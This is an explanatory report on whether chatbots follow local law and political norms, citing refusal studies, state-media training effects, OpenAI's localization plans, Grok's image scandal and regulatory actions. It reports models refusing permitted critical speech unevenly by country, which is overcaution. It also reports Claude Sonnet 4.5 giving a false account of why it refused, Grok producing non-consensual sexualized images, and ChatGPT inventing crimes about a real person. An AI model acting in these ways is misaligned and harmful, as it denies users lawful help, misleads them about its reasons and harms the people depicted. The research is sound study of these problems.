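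Many Asians disagreed. More than a hundred non-governmental organizations from the region met in Bangkok just before the governments did and issued their own declaration, which supported universal human rights and rejected culture as an excuse for violating them. In 1994 the South Korean opposition politician Kim Dae-jung, who later became president, replied to Lee by citing Mencius, a Confucian philosopher who thought people could overthrow a king who governed badly. The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that Asia was too diverse to have one set of values and that its own traditions included arguments for tolerance and freedom.

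So a government's endorsement of the Bangkok Declaration or signature on the ICCPR is poor evidence of whether its people accept liberal rights. The activists in Bangkok didn't necessarily speak for the public either. In 1997, HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue Modes of Human Rights Understanding* discussed Taylor's proposal and left open who should take part in such a dialogue.

Taylor's distinction between norms and their justifications helps clarify what is in dispute. If Lee objected mainly to lawsuits and individualist philosophy, Singapore could protect the same norms by other means and for other reasons. But if he objected to the norm that citizens may ridicule their rulers, a different justification wouldn't remove the disagreement.

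A developer could try to bypass governments by asking people directly. In *An Empirical Approach to Political Liberalism*, the political theorist George Klosko similarly argues that philosophers who want principles that citizens can accept should start with surveys of what citizens believe, even though surveys are crude. The surveys he cites suggest that people often endorse rights in general but not in particular cases. In Canada in 1987, 61 per cent of respondents thought members of extreme political groups should be able to hold public rallies, but only 32 per cent would allow the group they disliked most to hold one. About a third of respondents in Britain in 1986 and in the United States in 1987 would have allowed their least-liked group to do so.

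These figures are old and come from only three countries, but a 2015 Pew Research Center survey of 38 countries found a similar gap between kinds of speech. In the median country, about 80 per cent of people said others should be free to criticize the government's policies in public, but only about 35 per cent said others should be free to make public statements that offend people's religion. The support for criticizing governments is a reason to let a model do so in most countries. The lower support for offending religion is closer to many blasphemy laws than to the UN Human Rights Committee's view of them. A developer looking for norms that people accept might therefore choose ones that protect less speech than human rights law requires.

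Rawls can reply that he sought principles acceptable to *reasonable* citizens, not whatever most people believe. Reasonable citizens want fair terms of cooperation and won't use the state to impose their own outlook on others. Someone who wants to jail people for insulting a religion may not qualify. Klosko objects that almost any principles could win a consensus if a philosopher chose the right definition of "reasonable". This is a serious danger for a developer, who could dismiss any unwelcome opinion in the same way. But if the developer counts everyone's opinion, people who want to silence a minority get a say in whether that minority may speak.

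Klosko excludes only people who can't live cooperatively with others. He concludes that Americans agree most broadly on democratic procedures and are less strongly committed to rights. In a 1992 survey, only 8 per cent of respondents disapproved of the basic constitutional structure of their government. This agreement looks more like Baier's constitutional consensus than an overlapping one. It would give a model a good reason not to help someone rig an election, but little guidance on what to write for a user who wants to insult one of the candidates.

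### Do principles for governments suit a chatbot?

Rawls designed his principles for a society's *basic structure*, meaning its main political, social and economic institutions. These institutions shape people's whole lives, and few people can realistically leave them. A chatbot company can't imprison anyone, and a user who dislikes its model can try another. Rawls's requirement to give reasons that everyone could accept applies to judges and legislators, but not to friends discussing politics. A company could argue that it likewise needs no public consensus to let its model write satire.

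*Toward a Theory of Justice for AI* gives part of an answer. Gabriel argues that AI increasingly affects how major institutions work, and that where it does, people can demand that it meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. This seems right for a system that helps decide who receives parole or welfare benefits, but less convincing for one that writes a birthday poem. The flyer falls somewhere in between. One refusal makes little difference, but if most people came to write with a few companies' models and those models all refused to mock rulers, there would probably be much less mockery.

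People who agree about what the state may ban can disagree about what a model should write. A devout Catholic and a secular liberal might both oppose a ban on flyers mocking the Pope, but the Catholic might think a decent assistant would decline to write such a flyer. A developer that wants both to accept its model's behaviour needs to know their views about assistants as well as about the state.

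### From shared principles to particular answers

Rawls warned that agreement on principles of justice is worthless unless people also agree on how to reason about them and what counts as evidence. Gerald Gaus, in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, argues that free reasoning leads people to disagree even about most political questions. The few on which Rawls can expect agreement are highly abstract. A defender of Rawls can answer that a constitution needs agreement only on essentials, and that elections and courts can settle the rest. But an AI model has to answer the user immediately, without an election or court to decide what an abstract principle means.

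Following Sunstein's approach, a developer could collect specific requests that people with different outlooks agree on how to answer, and train a model on those answers instead of on a phrase such as "respect privacy". Court decisions would be a useful source. The developer could then check whether ordinary people in each country accept the results.

But the model would still have to extend those examples to requests that nobody had discussed. Suppose people in Seoul, London and Ohio all agree that it should refuse to undress the woman in the photo, and the next user asks for a cartoon of a prime minister in his underwear. If the model has learned that the first image was wrong because the woman didn't consent, it may refuse the cartoon too. If it has learned that the image was wrong because it sexually humiliated her, it may draw the cartoon. The developer has to choose between those reasons,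 even though the people who agreed about the photo never did.

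## Do chatbots already answer differently by country?

Companies have released models across most of the world without settling these questions, and researchers have begun to measure how the models behave. Suppose the Thai student in Boston asks a Californian company's model, in Thai, for a flyer mocking the king of Thailand. Four features of the request could affect the answer:

- the user's location (Boston)
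- the language of the prompt (Thai)
- the country that the request is about (Thailand)
- the place where the developer made the model (California)

If only the location mattered, the student would get the same answer as anyone else in Boston, and the model might be following local law. If the language or the subject caused a refusal, Thai law could be limiting what someone in Massachusetts can write with the model's help. Most studies vary only one or two of these features, so a finding that chatbots "differ by country" can mean that their answers change with the user's location, the language or the subject.

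### The country asked about

In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, varying the country that each request was about. It chose five jurisdictions with permissive laws on criticizing authority and five with restrictive ones. Two of the seven requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a leader. The other two were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

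Each request named one of four targets in each jurisdiction. For Thailand, two of the four were the king by title and the king by name. The researchers wrote every prompt in English, sent it from Australia and repeated it five times, and got 13,524 usable answers. They counted evasions as refusals, including when a model wrote a flyer praising the king.

The models refused 14 per cent of the requests for critical flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions, and 34 per cent of those about restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The estimate is imprecise because the sample included only ten jurisdictions, and its confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 27.

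The average hides large differences between models. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

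Three of these models had essentially no gap, so language models don't inevitably have one. Google made both a model with no gap and a model with a large one. An American model had the widest gap in the table, so Chinese censorship rules can't be the whole explanation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand by name and wrote all five about King Charles. It also refused four out of five about President Erdoğan of Turkey, and one of those refusals included the claim that it wouldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". That claim was false, because it wrote every flyer about President Trump. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. Gemini 3 Pro refused most of the flyers about the Thai king and all of those about the king of Cambodia, and nearly always mentioned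 the laws against insulting a monarch.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It protects political speech and the Board classed it as permissive, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 7.5 per cent of requests about the other four permissive countries and 47.5 per cent of those about Taiwan. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 47.5 and 82.5 per cent. This suggests that the models had learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject, perhaps because China claims the island, and not that they had learned which governments punish their critics.

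The other requests produced no significant gap in refusals. Models declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. They declined the violent requests 94 per cent of the time for permissive jurisdictions and 92 per cent for restrictive ones. So the models weren't more reluctant to discuss restrictive countries in general.

When the chatbots did give opinions, they were more likely to say the user should support a permissive government, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive one. When they advised against protest, they mentioned "risk" in their reasoning in 57 per cent of answers about restrictive jurisdictions and 12 per cent of answers about permissive ones. Much of this looks like concern for the protester, and the advice may be good for someone in Riyadh.

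### Is it censorship by proxy?

The Board suggests that models may be applying restrictive laws to people those laws don't govern, which it says could amount to "censorship-by-proxy". Its example is a group in Brisbane that wants to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. Australian law allows the protest, but a model might be less likely to help make flyers for it.

The study didn't quite test this example. Its flyer prompt described a protest in the country concerned, and nothing in it placed the user in Australia. A model could reasonably infer that someone planned to hand out the flyer in Bangkok, where that might lead to years in prison. Refusing would still be a poor response when a warning would do, but it would be a misjudged attempt to protect someone rather than an attempt to apply Thai law to an Australian.

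The limerick is a better test because its prompt mentioned no protest. Most models refused it less often than the flyer, which suggests that some of the flyer refusals were due to the protest. Researchers could test the Brisbane example directly by stating where the protest would take place and keeping the target the same.

The Board acknowledges that it can't identify the cause. The training text might link certain rulers with danger, post-training might have made the model too cautious, or a company might have responded to government pressure. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor thinks that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. The word "proxy" suggests somebody acting on a government's behalf, but the study has no evidence of that.

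The results also call for caution because the researchers chose the ten jurisdictions by hand and used only two prompts for critical material. They reached the models through an API, the interface that software developers use, with the cloud providers' optional safety filters switched off, so people using the companies' own apps may get different answers. By contrast, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that among older models, such as Llama 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, those that often complied with requests about one country tended to comply with requests about others too.

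Newer models have appeared since March 2026, so the rates may be out of date. The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond to the study, but its report (Tang 2026, *Meta Oversight Board study*) includes no reply from them.

### Where the user is

A model reached through an API normally receives only text, so the user's location can affect the answer only if the company's other systems act on it or pass it to the model. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues looked for such effects in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They sent sensitive statements and questions to models through virtual private networks, which make a request appear to come from another country. They used 12 locations, 13 languages and 15 models, and collected more than 700,000 replies. They tested location only on the eight models that companies host online, because a model running on the researchers' own computers has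 no access to the user's location.

The researchers classed outright refusals as hard moderation and evasive, incomplete or misleading answers as soft moderation. They counted it as soft moderation when a model replied that it strongly disagreed with the statement that gay people are a burden to society. Their moderation rates include both categories, and therefore many replies that most people wouldn't call censorship.

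Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, at 33.0 per cent against an average of 29.8 per cent. But OpenAI and Google didn't serve users there, so the Russian figure covers only models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI. Across the whole study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate of any model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the lowest, so the Russian result may largely reflect which models were available there.

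Comparing one model across locations avoids this problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50 per cent of its replies to statements about German politics when the request came from India, about 35 per cent when it came from Germany, and about 29 per cent when it came from Brazil. The difference between India and Brazil was statistically significant.

Local law seems unlikely to explain this, since India has no obvious reason to restrict talk of German politics more tightly than Germany does. Google might have used different filters in different regions, or changed the model between tests, since this was a preview version. Lipphardt and colleagues also ran each query only once, so some of the variation could be chance. The result is evidence that a user's location can affect the answers, but not that the model adjusts to local law.

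A company can also tell the model where the user is. When Lipphardt and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5, which they ran on their own computers, its moderation rate didn't change significantly. But the information can affect answers in other ways. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models requests unrelated to geography, along with a note naming the user's country. When the note named Kiribati and the request was for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati.

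Without a note giving the user's country, the models almost never mentioned it in answers to a set of open-ended questions. When the country appeared in both a user profile and the system prompt, Llama 3.1-8B mentioned it in 31.7 per cent of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0 per cent of answers when it appeared in a profile above the question, but in only 3.8 per cent when it appeared in the system prompt. Even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" made Llama more likely to refer to the location, in phrases like "the kingdom of Unknown".

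Col and Chan measured references to places, not refusals, and some users would welcome local references. Their result still matters to a developer who wants a model to follow local law, because telling the model the jurisdiction may also affect answers that involve no legal question.

### The language of the prompt

Lipphardt and colleagues compared replies to the same statements translated into different languages. They classed 24.9 per cent of replies to Zulu prompts as soft moderation, compared with 14.3 per cent of replies to German ones. But German prompts drew more outright refusals than prompts in any other language. When refusals are added to soft moderation, the gap narrows to 33.8 per cent for Zulu against 27.6 per cent for German.

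Zulu speakers probably get worse answers because there is little Zulu text online, rather than because of South African law. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on little Zulu text and became overcautious as a result. A model might also misunderstand a Zulu sentence and give an irrelevant answer, which would count as an evasion.

The language of a prompt can also affect which country's law a model describes. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models sixty short prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They wrote each prompt in English and in Chinese, and classified 2,520 responses by the country whose rules the model assumed. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the responses to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3 per cent of the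 responses to Chinese prompts used China's.

All seven models leaned the same way, whether an American or a Chinese company made them. When they didn't have to give a single answer, their responses to English prompts often stayed general or compared several countries. Very short prompts may exaggerate the problem, because a real user would often mention a city or an employer. But the mistake is easy to make and hard for the user to notice. A Chinese speaker who has lost a job in Berlin, or a Kenyan who writes in English, could receive a fluent explanation of the wrong country's benefits.

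Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is or state which country its answer covers. This would also help determine which country's law applies. A developer with a perfect database of local rules could still apply the wrong ones if its model guessed the jurisdiction from the user's language.

### Where the model was made

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu tested whether a model's origin affects its answers by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models made in China and five made in the United States. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most of the models each question a hundred times.

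When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent. The models also differed in accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

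Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than government rules. If the Chinese models refused because they were trained on censored internet text, they should have refused much more in Chinese than in English, since far less English text than Chinese text comes from China. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just less capable, they should have done badly on all the questions, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much narrower on thirty less sensitive ones.

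The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before August 2023, when China's rules on generative AI took effect, and it refused far less than the later Chinese models. This may be a sign that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, which might explain its openness. Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation still seems the most likely main cause, because the law requires the companies to restrict political content and the refusals concentrate on the subjects it covers.

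A model's country of origin seems to affect its answers most when they concern that country's politics. In the Oversight Board's study, two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, refused to write critical material about restrictive countries about as often as Llama 4 Maverick, an American model. But when they gave opinions about China's leaders and institutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable every time and DeepSeek-R1 84 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable about Turkey's leaders and institutions only 2 per cent of the time.

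Chinese companies also run filters that are separate from the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that five popular services applied the same filters to users in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Users can avoid these filters by downloading the model, where the company allows it, and running it elsewhere, but the model keeps what it learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's political refusals appeared in several languages and passed to models that other developers had trained on its outputs. A company in Brazil could therefore have some of China's restrictions in a product that never connects to a Chinese server.

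### State media in the training text

A government can also affect models it has no power to regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that governments already do this through the text companies use to train models. Developers can collect state media for free, and other websites repeat it, while censors remove much of what contradicts it.

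The researchers traced this process in China by comparing a large public collection of Chinese training text with articles that the government had scripted or selected for publication. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the collection, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

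Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs that it included Chinese state media. They gave widely used models the first ten words of phrases typical of those media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them from memory.

Researchers further trained Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Chinese, on three different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. News that the state controlled but hadn't scripted and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects in the same direction, so some of the change came from Chinese text in general and not from the scripts.

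The effect also appears in commercial models. In an example Tang reports, ChatGPT answered in English that China isn't generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition of "democracy". The researchers have since repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to their *Model Audit*, every commercial model they tested was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

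The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only because its English answers were already strongly favourable. A company that checked its model only for consistency between languages could therefore miss a bias that appears in all of them.

People who write in Chinese may also hold different views from people who write in English, regardless of what their government publishes. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) partly avoids this problem by comparing simplified Chinese characters, used in mainland China, with traditional ones, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Seven American models gave more neutral and less opinionated answers to simplified prompts than to traditional prompts with the same meaning. Censorship could explain this difference, although people in Taiwan and the mainland would probably write differently about politics even without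 it.

Waight and colleagues then looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. They asked models politically sensitive questions in that language and in English, and had another model judge which answer was more favourable to the country's government. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour the government. Their updated *Cross-National Audit* reports the same pattern with newer models.

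This comparison is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of their studies could have other explanations. The training experiment makes their account more convincing because they changed the text themselves and saw the answers change. They found no evidence that any government had set out to influence foreign models, but they expect governments to try.

The finding also bears on how developers should treat agreement in training text. Fifty copies of an article, like fifty copies of a law, are weaker evidence than fifty separate judgments. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning specialist whom Tang quotes, suggests that developers not count thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of independent sources. Otherwise a model can learn a single ministry's account as if it were common opinion.

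### Whose law do the answers follow?

A Chinese chatbot that won't discuss Liu Xiaobo with a user in Beijing is following local law. When it also refuses a user in Singapore, it applies Chinese law to someone whom that law doesn't govern. This is the clearest case of a product applying one country's rules abroad, because the legal duty to filter is known and researchers observed such filtering in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

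Chatbots can also apply American law to people in other countries, though no American official asked for this. If a Londoner asks in English about unemployment benefits and the model answers with American rules, the Londoner gets the wrong law and could miss a deadline. The model may do this just because the United States is the most common country in its English training text.

The refusals to mock Thailand's king are harder to classify. Some of the models cited Thai law, and the pattern of refusals roughly matches which governments punish their critics. But refusals meant to protect a protester in Bangkok would follow much the same pattern, and the results for Taiwan fit neither explanation. In some languages, models give answers that favour a government, which spreads that government's point of view abroad but its law only indirectly.

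None of these studies shows a model changing its answer because the law where the user lives required it, though such changes may still exist. Lipphardt and colleagues varied where requests came from but didn't compare the replies with local statutes. Ablove and colleagues also tested from several places and found that the Chinese filters were the same in each. The Oversight Board sent all its requests from a country it wasn't assessing.

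A developer could learn more about its own model by changing one feature of a request at a time. It could request the flyer from Boston and from Bangkok, in Thai and in English, and about the Thai king and the British king, stating each time where the user planned to hand it out. If the model refused the Thai flyer only when it was meant for Bangkok, the refusal might be intended to follow local law or protect the user. If the model also refused when the flyer was meant for Boston, neither reason would justify the refusal.

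## How do companies and governments adapt AI models to local law?

Outside researchers who test chatbots can rarely tell why answers differ from country to country. But companies and regulators have explained some of the differences in published policies, official orders and press statements.

### OpenAI's rules for local versions

OpenAI adapts its models for governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Few countries can build a leading model, and OpenAI reported in its localization policy of 6 February 2026 that governments want systems they can build with the company, "not just systems translated into their language". The only pilot it named was a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. A law that forbids certain answers is much harder to accommodate than a local curriculum, which is unlikely to draw objections.

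OpenAI promises that localization will not change the balance of facts in ChatGPT's answers, though it may change their tone. It also promises that each answer will include a notice if the law makes ChatGPT leave something out, and a similar notice for anything added. If a country required ChatGPT to include the government's account of a border dispute, users would see that this part was an addition.

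These two promises can conflict, because leaving out a fact can change the balance of the rest. Suppose a law forbids mentioning that police opened fire at a protest. ChatGPT could describe the protesters' demands accurately and add that the law prevents it from discussing how the protest ended. Readers would know something was missing but might not guess how serious it was.

The October 2025 *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company more freedom to adapt its models than the February policy does, because it includes an exception for legal compliance that the policy leaves out. Localization may also override the guidelines, one of which is that the model should never avoid a topic just because it is sensitive. OpenAI's example is a question about Tiananmen Square, which the model should answer by describing the protests and massacre of 1989. Since this is only a guideline, OpenAI could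 let a local version of ChatGPT decline the question even where no law required it to. The rules on honesty and objectivity rank higher, so OpenAI couldn't have ChatGPT describe the square as a symbol of national pride and leave out the massacre, except perhaps under the exception for legal compliance.

Most of these promises cover only the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. So does its March 2026 pledge never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models, and organizations that buy ChatGPT for their staff, to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. In one *Model Spec* example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should comply, even though the user may not know about the instruction.

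A government customer could perhaps give a model a political line in the same way. OpenAI's red lines would still apply, including its bans on persecution, manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes", but a chatbot that praised a monarchy might comply with all of them.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for the news site Semafor that the company was building a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the project thought this version might restrict some content, and one person who had worked on it said the Emirates hoped it would present a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, OpenAI's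 partner.

OpenAI officials told Semafor that the Emirati government would use this version. Everyone else in the Emirates would still have the global ChatGPT, which OpenAI planned to restrict only where Emirati law prohibits content. In Albergotti's example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request violates local law. That message would be less informative than the notice OpenAI promised, which has to specify what kind of information is missing.

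The two versions would also differ technically, because OpenAI would adapt the government's version by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. This changes only the fine-tuned copy, so users in other countries wouldn't notice. But fine-tuning is harder for outsiders to inspect than a list of blocked topics. The pledge of March 2026 mentions system messages but not fine-tuning.

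The report about the political line rests on one anonymous source, who described what the Emirates hoped for rather than what OpenAI had agreed to. Neither side appears to have announced the finished product since. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on government services, energy and investment. The state news agency's account, published by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), mentions neither a specially tuned ChatGPT nor any limits on content. One agreement commits OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary to spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools, so it could still lead to a tuned version.

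OpenAI has financial reasons to accommodate the Emirates. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in 2025. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) noted that OpenAI was seeking more money from Middle Eastern investors when it signed the November agreements. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, G42 is also a partner in a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. None of this shows that investors have influenced ChatGPT's answers.

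One of the November agreements adapts AI to local law in a less contentious way. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes a project that turns a set of Abu Dhabi's regulations into a form AI systems can read. The systems check permit applications against these rules, starting with food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, cites a senior official who dates the partnership to early 2026. The developer doesn't have to train local law into the model's weights, so if a food import rule changes, officials can update the text without retraining the model.

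### Grok's two blocks

X and its AI company, xAI, adapted Grok quickly and under pressure after users had it undress people in photographs in January 2026. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire" and that 2 per cent of the people appeared to be minors (cited in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

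Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. Kurtenbach (2026) adds in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that France and India issued warnings and that the Philippines was preparing its own block.

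X announced two restrictions later on 14 January. The first stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and it applied to all users worldwide. The second geoblocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X didn't name those jurisdictions in its statement.

A reporter or regulator would need that list to check whether the geoblock worked. The law was also unsettled in some places. England already banned sharing fake intimate images, but its ban on making them didn't take effect until February, so X would have had to decide whether its block should cover an English user who kept the picture private.

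The global rule was easier to test, and it had gaps. X had said that only paying subscribers could create or edit images, but the day after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free accounts could still edit them through a button on X and on Grok's own website and app. A free account in California could also still generate images of people in bikinis, but this doesn't show that the geoblock failed, since X may have considered such images legal there.

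In a larger test by Reuters, reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues, told Grok that the people shown didn't consent, and asked for sexualized versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The reporters used the Grok chatbot, whereas X's promise referred to the Grok account that posts public replies on X. X may therefore have kept its promise as worded, but that wouldn't protect a woman whose colleague used the chatbot to undress her in a photo.

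Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok later in January, and Indonesia did so at the start of February, after X promised further safeguards. All three had blocked the whole product, including its lawful uses, to stop one function. This gave them leverage that complaining about individual images would not have.

### Privacy complaints in Europe

Italy had used the same tactic against ChatGPT three years earlier. In March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, hadn't told the people concerned, and didn't check users' ages. It also said ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy and showing users there a message about the order.

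ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks. OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, an age check, and a form for people in Europe to object to their data being used in training. People could also ask OpenAI to delete false information about them, but the company told the Garante that it couldn't yet correct such errors in the model itself. Most of the changes Italy obtained were therefore to the service around the model, and ChatGPT's answers stayed much the same.

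In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then, the changes OpenAI had made to get back into Italy were almost three years old, so the threat of losing a market had achieved more than the fine.

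Correcting false statements has remained difficult. In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but couldn't correct the date. A year later noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It said he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of any crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Noyb was concerned that the model might still contain the false account.

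A filter can stop a false story from reaching users even if the model would still produce it. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually helped expose the scheme. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name or the names of several other people who had complained. The filter applied in every country, so an American who wanted to read about Hood's work as a whistleblower couldn't get an answer. Users saw only an error message that didn't mention defamation or Australia.

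### Election questions in India

Governments can also get a model changed without passing a law. In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister publicly accused Google of breaking India's criminal code and its rules for internet companies. Google apologized and called the model unreliable. On 1 March the government advised companies to get its permission before releasing untested AI models. It dropped that advice two weeks later, after the industry complained.

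In between, Google announced that Gemini would no longer answer many questions about elections in India. Someone who asked about a party or candidate got a reply that Gemini was still learning how to answer and a suggestion to use Google Search. Google called the restriction a precaution.

Google had already announced in December 2023 that it would restrict Gemini's election answers, and it applied similar limits in the United States and other countries voting in 2024. The row with the minister may therefore have made Google more cautious in India without being the reason for the policy. Users had no way of knowing that Google had chosen to restrict the answers, because "still learning" suggests a technical limitation. OpenAI's later policy would have required the answer to mention any legal requirement, but there may have been none.

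### China's rules for chatbots

China regulates what models write more directly than any of these governments. Seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. A service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same list includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, so it combines rules that most countries share with rules that protect the government. A company that finds its model has produced forbidden content must stop the output, report it to the authorities and fix the problem, for example by training the model further.

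A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Officials test the model before its release. The company also hands over its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used in its own tests.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets out what a model must do to pass. The company has to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. The model therefore has to discuss the political system in a way the regulator accepts, and a developer can't pass by training it to avoid politics altogether.

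Under the standard, companies should also check each source of training text before using it and reject any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. A national standard with the same general approach replaced this document in November 2025. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a general article on AI.

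China's approach therefore affects the training data, the weights and the filters, whereas X tried to satisfy its critics mainly with filters and geoblocks. The *Interim Measures* require companies to disclose a service's intended users and purpose, but not to tell users when an answer leaves something out. A student in Shanghai who gets an evasive reply about 1989 can't tell from the reply whether the model lacks the information or the company has restricted its answers to comply with the law.

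The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't require a Chinese company to censor its chatbot in Singapore, but researchers found that five popular services use the same filters there. Perhaps the companies want to avoid paying for a second system, or fear that officials would punish them for what their models write abroad.

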